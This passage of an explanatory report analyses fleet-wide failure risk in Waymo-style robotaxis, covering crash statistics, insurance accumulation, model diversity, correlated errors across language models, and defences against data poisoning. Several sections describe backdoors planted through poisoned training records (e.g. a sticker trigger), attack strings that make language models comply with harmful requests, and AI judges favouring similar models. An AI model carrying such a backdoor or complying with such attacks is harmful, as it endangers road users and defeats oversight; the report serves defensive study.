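A shared policy may still be the better choice if it crashes much less often on average. The latest insurer-backed comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and about 222 billion human-driven miles, excluding freeways, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

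Robotaxi companies had to report minor bumps that few human drivers would mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, which put Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on very few crashes.

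Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which incidents a reasonable person would report is subjective. Their human baseline covers wider areas than Waymo served and includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The results may not apply to other robotaxi companies, which do not publish enough mileage data for the same comparison.

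Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the comparison divided crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo puts that reduction at 96% for crashes with injuries.

Insurance claims show the same pattern. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall. Even compared with newer human-driven cars that have features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to Waymo (2024). Because these methods have different weaknesses and their results favor Waymo, its average advantage is probably real on the streets where it has driven most.

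The other advantage is that one correction can repair every copy. Waymo announced its fleet-wide fix for power cuts three days after the San Francisco stoppage, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). No single update can correct tired human drivers, and the extra crashes after the clock change appeared both before and after 2007.

But this kind of repair prevents most of the harm only if the fault first appears in a few cars, as it did with the towed pickup. If a backdoor were set to trigger in every car at once, there might be no such warning, and the correction would come after the disaster. A correction may also fail, as the later school-bus violations suggest, and because it is itself an update, it can carry a new fault to every car.

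### When one bad day cancels the gain

Suppose human drivers would have 10 serious crashes a year over a fleet's mileage and the automated fleet has 2. The fleet then avoids 8 a year. If a fleet-wide event would cause $C$ serious crashes, the yearly probability at which it cancels the gain is

$$b = \frac{H - A}{C}$$

where $H$ is the human total and $A$ is the fleet's ordinary total. For an event with 400 crashes, $b$ is 8/400, or 2%. Below that probability the fleet is safer on average even after counting the event, and above it human drivers are.

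| Serious crashes in the event | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent to one event in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 400 | 2% | 50 years |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 250 years |

According to Waymo's figures, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or worse over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. A single event with roughly 55 such crashes would cancel the whole gain. In the earlier example, a backdoor made about 2,000 cars fail within an hour. That event would reach 55 crashes if only one failure in 36 caused a serious injury.

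The safety gain is growing quickly, though. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the cars had driven 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Six months later, the total for those areas was 262.7 million. At that pace, the cars avoid about 37 serious crashes a year, and the break-even probability of a single event causing 400 such crashes is about 9% a year. A larger fleet would avoid more crashes, but a single event could also cause more, so growth does not necessarily make the trade-off safer.

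Past mileage can't establish the probability of such an event. If 4,000 cars drive for a year, they provide 4,000 car-years of evidence about ordinary crashes but only one fleet-year of evidence about joint failures. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Six years without a mass-injury event would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 39%. Showing that the probability is below 2% would take almost 150 years without an event, and even that record would lose much of its value with the next update.

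A single event with 400 serious crashes would be worse than 400 separate crashes, even though the number of crashes is the same, because it would overload ambulances and hospitals. Money for compensation could also run short. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that broad promises of compensation can fail when many people need payment at once.

A disaster might also end the service. Teoh and colleagues note that two infamous crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged one. If a 400-crash event closed the example fleet for ten years, another 80 crashes that the fleet would have prevented would happen, and the break-even probability would fall from 2% to about 1.7%.

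Some people would go further and treat a disaster as worse than the sum of its injuries, perhaps because a whole community suffers together. If each crash in the event counted double, the break-even probability would be 1%. People who reject that value judgement still have to allow for the practical harms.

### What crash rates per mile leave out

A crash rate doesn't show whether crashes were isolated or clustered, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for clustering. Waymo calculates its intervals with a Poisson method, which assumes that crashes occur independently. The intervals therefore allow for chance variation but not for the possibility that a shared fault will affect the whole fleet.

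Waymo also pools the miles from different software releases, because each release alone has too few crashes for firm conclusions. Pooling can hide a bad release. Suppose one release ran on every car for two weeks and raised injury crashes to ten times Waymo's usual rate. At the pace of early 2026, two weeks is about 7 million miles, or 2.6% of the pooled total. Waymo's overall reduction in injury-causing crashes would fall only from 82% to 78%.

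Crash rates leave out many harmful failures. They include a collision in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not a delay to an ambulance behind it. Hundreds of cars could block junctions for an evening and barely change the crash rate. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, so it would have missed any crashes in the freeway work zones that Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location. That would make crash rates easier to check, but regulators would also need the software version and the largest number of cars that failed within any one hour. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* similarly lists whether vehicles are running up-to-date software among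 the data problems insurers may face.

Permits could deal with joint failures more directly. After the San Francisco stoppage, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for robotaxi fleets above a certain size to meet additional permit requirements. Operators would have to show that they could handle large-scale failures, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

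Koopman wanted regulators to require proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake, and told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Cummings called for federal regulation of remote operations, with backup arrangements for catastrophic failures. A threshold based on fleet size is sensible because a company's crash rate can stay level while the most damage it could cause in one day grows with every car it adds. Drills would be better at exposing an overloaded help desk than a backdoor, because a drill can only test triggers its planners have thought of.

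### How insurers price losses that arrive together

Insurers call the problem accumulation, which *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) describes as many policyholders having claims within a short period. Storm claims accumulate because the policyholders live near one another, so an insurer can spread its risk by covering homes in different regions. Covering robotaxis in both Phoenix and Atlanta gives much less protection if they run the same software version. Cyber insurers have a similar problem with cloud services. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains that one massive outage could instantly produce many claims.

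Accumulation affects the price because insurers need capital to survive bad years. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (2013) gives the basic premium as

$$P = E[L] + \eta K + e$$

where $E[L]$ is the expected loss, $K$ is the capital the insurer sets aside, $\eta$ is the yearly return that its investors expect on that capital, and $e$ is expenses.

Suppose each serious crash costs $1 million, investors expect a 10% annual return on their capital, and the insurer holds enough capital to cover the worst year in 200. If human drivers crash independently and average 10 serious crashes a year, they would have about 19 in such a year. The insurer would need about $9 million in capital beyond the expected loss of $10 million. The premium before expenses, which covers the expected loss and the return to investors, would be about $11 million.

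At its break-even point, the automated fleet has 2 ordinary crashes a year and a 2% chance of an event that causes 400 crashes. Its expected loss is also $10 million, but its worst year in 200 costs about $400 million. The premium before expenses is about $49 million, more than four times as much for the same average number of crashes. The capital rule has a serious gap, however, because an insurer that followed it literally would hold almost no capital for the same event if its yearly probability were 0.4%, which is rarer than one year in 200.

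Insurers can also cap what they pay or exclude certain causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) assesses accumulation risk from AI as currently low or manageable through exclusions, but predicts that this will change quickly as more businesses depend on the same few models. It also describes accumulation as the most uncertain part of the price.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no publicly documented product that covered losses at many insured companies when an AI model they share fails. Insurers usually require losses to be independent, which these are not, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case.

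That research concerns AI in general. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet is a somewhat different case, because one policy with a fixed limit can cap the insurer's loss however many cars crash. But if several fleet owners buy the same driving system, a single bad update could produce claims on all their policies, which is closer to the problem Leung and colleagues describe.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes private insurance for ordinary failures and a public or pooled fund for shared ones. Leung and colleagues think a government backstop is the arrangement least likely to appear soon, partly because no large AI loss has yet forced governments to create one. They expect insurers to rely first on tighter limits and exclusions, which protect the insurer but leave the uncovered loss with the fleet's owner, or with the injured if the owner can't pay.

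## Running different models in one fleet

An operator can limit a joint failure by putting different driving models in its cars, an approach called model diversity. The models must differ enough not to share faults, and it is hard to be sure that they do. Software engineers have tested this since the 1980s and found that separately written programs share more faults than their builders expected.

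### Two uses for a second model

An operator could give different vehicles different models. This limits how many vehicles one fault can stop, though it doesn't make any individual vehicle safer. Alternatively, the operator could install several models in every vehicle and have them check one another, to try to prevent the failure altogether.

Suppose an operator divides $N$ cars into $k$ equal groups, each with its own model. Every model has the same yearly probability $f$ of a fault that stops all the cars running it, and the faults are independent. The average number of cars stopped per year is

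$$k \times f \times \frac{N}{k} = fN$$

The number of groups cancels out, so for a fleet of 4,000 cars with $f$ at 2%, splitting the fleet changes only the size and frequency of the failures.

| Models in the fleet | Cars stopped by one fault | Some group fails about once in | Average cars stopped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 50 years | 80 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 25 years | 80 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 13 years | 80 |
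| 8 | 500 | 7 years | 80 |

Splitting the fleet helps only if harm grows faster than in proportion to the number of stopped cars. In the towing example, 4,000 cars that stop together wait a total of 200,000 hours, while 1,000 cars wait a total of 12,500. Even if failures are four times as frequent, the average yearly wait falls by three quarters. In the insurance example, if four independent groups each have a 2% yearly chance of an event with 100 crashes, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the premium before expenses falls from about $49 million to about $20 million.

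The drawback is that group failures happen about $k$ times as often. If a city would ban robotaxis after one evening of failures, the ban would probably come sooner.

The split also doesn't protect against faults that all the models share. If a tenth of the faults in this example were common to every model, the whole fleet would still stop about once in 500 years, no matter how many models it used.

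Using several models in one vehicle is an older idea. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. Several teams write a program to the same specification, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority wins. With three versions that each fail with probability $p$, independently of one another, the vote fails with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

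If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, that is about 3 in a million.

With only two versions, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which version to trust. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems of this kind. In the Airbus A310, the flap and slat controls disconnected if their two programs disagreed by too much, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

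The equivalent for a robotaxi would be to stop, which can do serious harm if many cars do it together. Suppose every car in a fleet carries the same two models, one of which has a backdoor. When the trigger appears across a city, the models disagree in every car that encounters it, so all those cars stop. If the operator had instead put one model in each half of the fleet, the backdoor would have affected only half the cars. Adding a third model to each car would let the two clean models outvote the one with the backdoor, but each car would need more computing power.

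Voting is also harder for driving than for a yes-or-no decision. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both paths may be safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle, so the car would have to choose one complete path.

### Software monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known argument for diversity across many machines. At the time, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the US. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. The report's publisher, a trade association, had criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case, but the argument does not depend on which company is dominant.

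Geer and colleagues distinguished between having spare machines and having different ones. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but are little use against an attack that can reach every copy, just as a farmer with two fields of the same crop can lose both to one blight. Geer later wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word "monoculture" to computing, in 1997.

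In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, a critic named Gartenberg soon objected that any popular system attracts attackers, and that Macintosh users had suffered plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was larger. That may well be right, but it is compatible with the case for diversity. A second popular system would bring more attacks, but each would reach fewer machines. The objection is stronger if an attacker has the resources to prepare attacks on both systems and launch them together.

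Running different models protects a fleet only if the models have different flaws. Mac and Linux machines escaped the CrowdStrike crash, but those operating systems differ from Windows in many ways. Driving models in one fleet would all do the same job, like programs written to a single specification, so they may share flaws.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They generated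 a different set of tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

The result was 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many.

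| Programs that failed in the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

By these counts, using different programs still gave some protection. When one program failed, each of the others had, on average, about a 1.8% chance of failing in the same test. That is 36 times what independence would predict, but an exact copy would have failed every time. A majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed in about 37 tests per million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one test per million. The figure of 37 is pessimistic because it includes votes in which the two failing programs gave different wrong answers.

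The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against assuming that different programs fail independently than against using them. Knight and Leveson similarly concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it never works.

Some of the programmers had independently made the same mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, a program could measure the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs, and the common faults they had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities.

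The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two recent studies repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many joint failures.

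### Why some situations are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together without any contact between their authors. Imagine all the programs that people might write to one specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of them that fail on input $x$. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is

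$$P_{\text{both}} = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence would give the squared average. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it can't be negative. Two programs therefore fail independently only if all the inputs that occur are equally hard.

Suppose 1% of road scenes are difficult, and a tenth of all possible driving models get each one wrong, while every model handles the rest. A model then fails in 1 scene in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two models would fail together in one scene in a million. In this example they fail together in one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, because all their failures fall within the same 1% of scenes. A pickup being towed at an angle may be such a scene, since it could confuse many models that had never seen one.

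Adding voters can make failure more likely. If 60% of possible models would get a scene wrong, a single model fails there 60% of the time, but a vote among three fails about 65% of the time because voting amplifies whatever most models tend to do.

The formula assumes that all the programs come from one population. If models A and B come from deliberately different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and the probability becomes

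$$P_{\text{both}} = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same scenes are hard for both models. It is negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. For example, low sun might blind a camera-based model but hardly affect a lidar-based one. When the covariance is negative, the pair does better than if their failures were independent, a result Ghanem credits to the researchers Littlewood and Miller. An operator who wants diversity should therefore vary the sensors and training methods deliberately, not just ask two teams to build the same thing. Running old and new versions side by side during an update provides only weak diversity, because they usually have so much in common.

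### Learned models make similar mistakes

Most of the evidence on learned models comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

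Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

This measure records how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. If two models improve from 80% to 95% accuracy, they will be wrong together on fewer questions, even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Agreement still matters when models vote, because two identical wrong answers can win.

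Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy. They started from a measure of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. In the simplest version, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to take account of which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is. They found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

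They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as right, and 67% of a rival's, although the rival had scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. This matters for Waymo because its policy and Critic derive from the same underlying model. A second driving model would add less protection if the same Critic approved both.

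*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. That probably overstates how much the models have in common, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies tested driving models. Two models from one robotaxi company would probably share road recordings, sensors and labelling software, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be less alike than those of the models studied.

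### How many attacks defeat a pool of models

An attacker doesn't need every model to have the same weakness if a handful of attacks can cover them all. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October, turned this into a measure. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models:

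$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\big\{\,|V| : V \text{ defeats at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\,\big\}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $V$ is a set of attacks, $|V|$ is its size, and $\delta$ is the share of models that the attacker can leave undefeated. In a pool of eight, the value for defeating every model is 1/8 if one attack defeats them all and 1 if each model requires its own attack. A low value means the models share weaknesses.

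The researchers began with three pools of 20 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In another, the training data and methods also varied, and in the most diverse pool, the networks' designs varied too. Defeating the most diverse pool took noticeably more distinct attacks. Retraining the same design from new random weights is the easiest way to produce a second model, but this result suggests that it adds less protection than changing the design.

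They then tested eight language models from five developers against attacks, each a string of text added to a harmful request to make a model comply. They fine-tuned all eight models on the outputs of one "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, and then on those of a second, Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they measured the average number of distinct attacks needed to defeat a given share of the eight models.

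| Training of the eight models | Attacks to defeat all eight | Attacks to defeat half |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| After learning from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| After also learning from Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Even in the original pool, two attacks were typically enough to defeat half the models. In a less varied pool of six models, five of them from the same family, the number of attacks needed to defeat every model fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. These numbers may be too high, because the search may have missed an attack that works on more models.

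In a pool of ten small language models, learning from a shared teacher reduced the models' average individual robustness by 5.3%, but it reduced the pool's systemic robustness, measured at the threshold of defeating 85% of the pool, by 15%. Testing the models one at a time would have missed much of this drop.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attacked image and language models that were already trained, through their inputs. They did not poison any training data or test any robots, so the figures don't show how many of a fleet's models a poisoner could corrupt. But their result is a warning for companies that, like Waymo, train the models in their cars to imitate larger teacher models. Two student models could inherit the same weaknesses from one teacher even if their designs differ.

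### Keeping a poisoned record out of most models

Many models may share an accidental fault, such as failing on a towed pickup, because the scene is hard. A backdoor triggered by an odd sticker on a traffic light affects only models that learned from the poisoned records. A fleet's models could therefore have very different designs and still all have the same backdoor, because they trained on the same data.

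The direct remedy is to separate the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into $k$ parts that don't overlap, train one model on each part, and take a majority vote. Since each record trains only one model, a poisoned record can alter at most one vote. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then $r$ poisoned records can't change the result as long as

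$$r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

The gap is divided by two because moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows it by two. If 40 of 50 models choose to brake and ten choose to drive on, 14 poisoned records cannot reverse the decision, whatever they contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not affect models trained without poisoned data.

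The guarantee is much weaker on harder tasks. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers on at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted training images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs of objects. Each model is trained on a small fraction of the data, so on a difficult task the models make more mistakes and the votes are closer.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that if its conjecture is right and the models use the most data-efficient learner, no other defence can do much better than this one. But if a rare road scene takes 100,000 examples to learn, an operator with a million records can train at most ten models that handle it. About five well-placed corrupted records might then change the result of the vote.

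The same separation can limit damage without voting if each group of cars runs a model trained on its own part of the data. A single poisoned record then affects at most $1/k$ of the fleet. But an attacker will usually supply more than one record, so the damage also depends on how the operator assigns records to groups.

Levine and Feizi's method uses a hash, a calculation that assigns records to the parts more or less at random. Suppose there are four models and a backdoor needs 250 poisoned records in one model's training data, which was enough in the experiments on language models. Suppose also that the attacker stages all the scenes in one place.

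| Poisoned records from one place | Scattered at random | Grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | About 62 per model, probably too few for any backdoor | One model corrupted |
| 1,200 | About 300 per model, so all four corrupted | One model corrupted |

Assigning records to models at random forces an attacker to produce more of them, but an attacker who produces enough corrupts the whole fleet. Grouping records by source limits a local attacker to one model, however many records they produce. Grouping is the better protection if poisoning takes only a few records, as it did for the robot arm, where three bad episodes were enough. If 12 such records were assigned at random among four models, each model would have only about a 3% chance of receiving none.

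"Source" also needs a careful definition. If the operator groups records by car, a staged scene at a busy junction will enter every group, because cars from every group drive past it. Grouping by place confines the staged scene to one group, along with the records from a hacked car that stays in one city. It does not stop an attacker who works in several cities, or one who tampers with the central store after the records arrive.

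Some later methods no longer keep each model's training data strictly separate. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), each part of the data helps train several models. This improves the guarantee when the models vote, but it would be a poor choice for separate groups of cars because one poisoned record could reach more than one group.

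A shared base model can undo the guarantee completely. Many robot policies start from the same pretrained network, and operators may also adapt one base model to several areas. Poisoned data used to train the base model can affect every model built from it. Zhou and colleagues found that a backdoor planted directly in the base model can also survive later training.

An attacker could also get around the separation by making the operator's automatic labelling software mislabel a scene. The same error can then enter all four training sets, even though no recording appears in more than one. Levine and Feizi have a variant in which every model uses all the unlabelled images and only the labels are separate. They claim protection for it only against false labels, not against inserted images, because the models share the images.

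### What several models cost

Splitting the training data leaves each model with less to learn from. If the fleet has recorded a rare scene 40 times, each of four models gets about ten examples, and a recording made in Phoenix improves only a quarter of the cars. This could be the largest drawback, since the main advantage of a fleet is that its cars learn from one another's experience. None of these studies measured the effect for driving.

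Even a small loss of quality could matter. Suppose a fleet running only the best of four models would have two serious crashes a year, and a fleet running only one of the others would have 10% more. Splitting the fleet equally among all four gives 2.15 crashes a year. The split does not reduce the average number of crashes from shared faults, so the operator accepts more ordinary crashes in return for fewer crashes on the worst day.

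Training four models, each on a different quarter of the records, may take roughly as much computing in total as training one model on all of them. Training each model on all the records takes about four times as much computing and removes the protection against poisoned records. Voting also requires each vehicle's on-board computer to run several models at once.

Writing $N$ versions of an ordinary program costs about $N$ times as much as writing one, but The Shape of Code notes that language models have made this much cheaper. That helps less with driving policies, because much of their cost comes from recording and testing. Each model also needs its own simulations, safety review and corrections. If the school-bus fault had appeared in four models, Waymo would have had to fix and check all four.

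*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how removing the faults found in testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Operators could save money by running every model through the same tests, but the faults that remain would be the ones those tests miss, and they may be much the same in every model.

Road testing is the hardest cost to reduce. If a fleet drives $m$ miles without a death, and deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

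$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

After a model drives 275 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is about 1.09 per 100 million miles, close to the average for US traffic. If four unrelated models each have to meet that standard, the fleet needs 1.1 billion miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 92 million miles in six months, one model would take about a year and a half and four would take about six years. A larger fleet would take less time, but each major update could restart the count.

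*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, by Popov (2025) of City St George's, University of London, describes how a fleet can pool its evidence on how dangerous different driving conditions are, such as light traffic or bad weather. Each car also records how much of its own driving falls under each condition, so it can estimate its own risk without waiting to have accidents itself. A fleet that divides its evidence loses some of this benefit.

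Popov tested the method on an invented fleet of five cars that each drove 100 miles. One car spent 45 of its miles in the most dangerous conditions. Using only that car's records gave a higher and more uncertain estimate of its risk than using the whole fleet's records. Popov found no real accident database with enough detail for the method, so the example shows how pooling records works but not how much it would help an actual operator. The method also assumes that the risk in one condition is unrelated to the risk in another, although Popov acknowledges that one fault could cause accidents in several conditions.

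Pooling the miles driven by different cars makes sense when the cars run the same model. If an operator runs four models, it can combine their miles only by assuming that the models behave alike. The more alike they are, the more reasonable this is, but the less protection they offer against a common fault. An operator therefore can't claim both that its models are independent and that one model's safe miles count in full for another.

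Proving through road testing that two models fail independently is close to impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Suppose two models each make a dangerous error once in a million miles. If their errors are independent, both will make one in the same mile about once in a trillion miles. Confirming that rate would take about three trillion miles without a joint error, or more than 16,000 years at Waymo's pace. Disproving independence can be much quicker, since a few joint failures may be enough.

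An operator can get some of the benefit more cheaply by using the second model only for testing. It would train that model on separate data and run both models on the same recordings before each release. Engineers would then examine the scenes where the models disagree. This could expose a backdoor, because the poisoned recordings contain the trigger. A model trained on them would accelerate at the sticker, while the other would probably brake. The comparison would miss any fault that both models share, and it would expose the backdoor only if the operator had kept the poisoned recordings out of the second model's training data.

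## Giving each region its own model

An operator can also give each region its own model, so that cars in Phoenix run one model and cars in Atlanta run another. This could keep a poisoned recording made in Phoenix from affecting Atlanta's cars, but that depends on how much the two models share, which can range from almost nothing to nearly everything.

### What a poisoned recording can reach

With separate training, the operator trains each region's model from scratch on that region's recordings. If $D_r$ is the data from region $r$ and $T$ is the training process, the region's weights are

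$$\theta_r = T(D_r)$$

When each region has its own model, a poisoned recording from Phoenix can change only the Phoenix model's weights. The regions may still share labelling software or a simulator.

With local adaptation, the operator trains one base model on pooled data and then trains a copy of it further on each region's recordings. Engineers call the extra training fine-tuning. The region's weights are then

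$$\theta_r = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_r$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the change that fine-tuning makes. A poisoned recording that the operator uses only for fine-tuning affects only $\Delta_r$. But if the operator also adds it to the pool for the next base model, it can reach Atlanta one version later.

When regions differ only in their maps and rules, all the cars share the same weights $\theta$, so a poisoned recording from Phoenix can change how every car drives. An error in the Phoenix map or rules affects only the cars in Phoenix.

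| Arrangement | Reach of a poisoned local recording | Reach of a poisoned base model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | One region | No base model exists |
| Local adaptation | One region, or all if the recording also enters the base model's data | Every region, unless fine-tuning removes the fault |
| Local maps and rules | Every region | Every region |

### What Waymo and Wayve describe

Waymo's accounts are consistent with its using one model everywhere, with local maps and rules. Waymo (2023) wrote that its updates work "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that when Waymo enters a new city, it compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. It refines the AI only where necessary and distributes the result in its regular software releases. In November 2026, Rivers reports, Waymo recalled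 all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall covered every city, which suggests that the software differs little between them.

London will test how well one model can handle different cities. According to Waymo (2026), local drivers first drove its cars by hand for tens of thousands of miles there, and the company then trained its system in a simulated London. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Saskia Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens and flashing lights mean different things in different cities. But he also said that the models improve with more diverse data, and Waymo trains them on recordings from its whole fleet. A scene that someone staged in London could therefore affect cars in Phoenix.

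A local rule can still limit the harm from a shared fault if the fault appears only on certain roads. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight times that cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then changed its software, but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California has banned Waymo from its freeways, which keeps the cars there away from the problem without changing the model. Such a ban would do little against a trigger that could appear on any street.

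The British company Wayve relies even more on a single model. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, with human supervision and no fine-tuning for any region. For 47% of the cities, Wayve had only sparse data from carmakers or other outside sources, and for 14% it had none. The company calls its approach federated learning, but it describes pooling many partners' datasets, not exchanging weight changes. Each partner contributes only a little data, but that offers little protection if the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the total, as it did in the experiments on language models.

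### When the law divides the data

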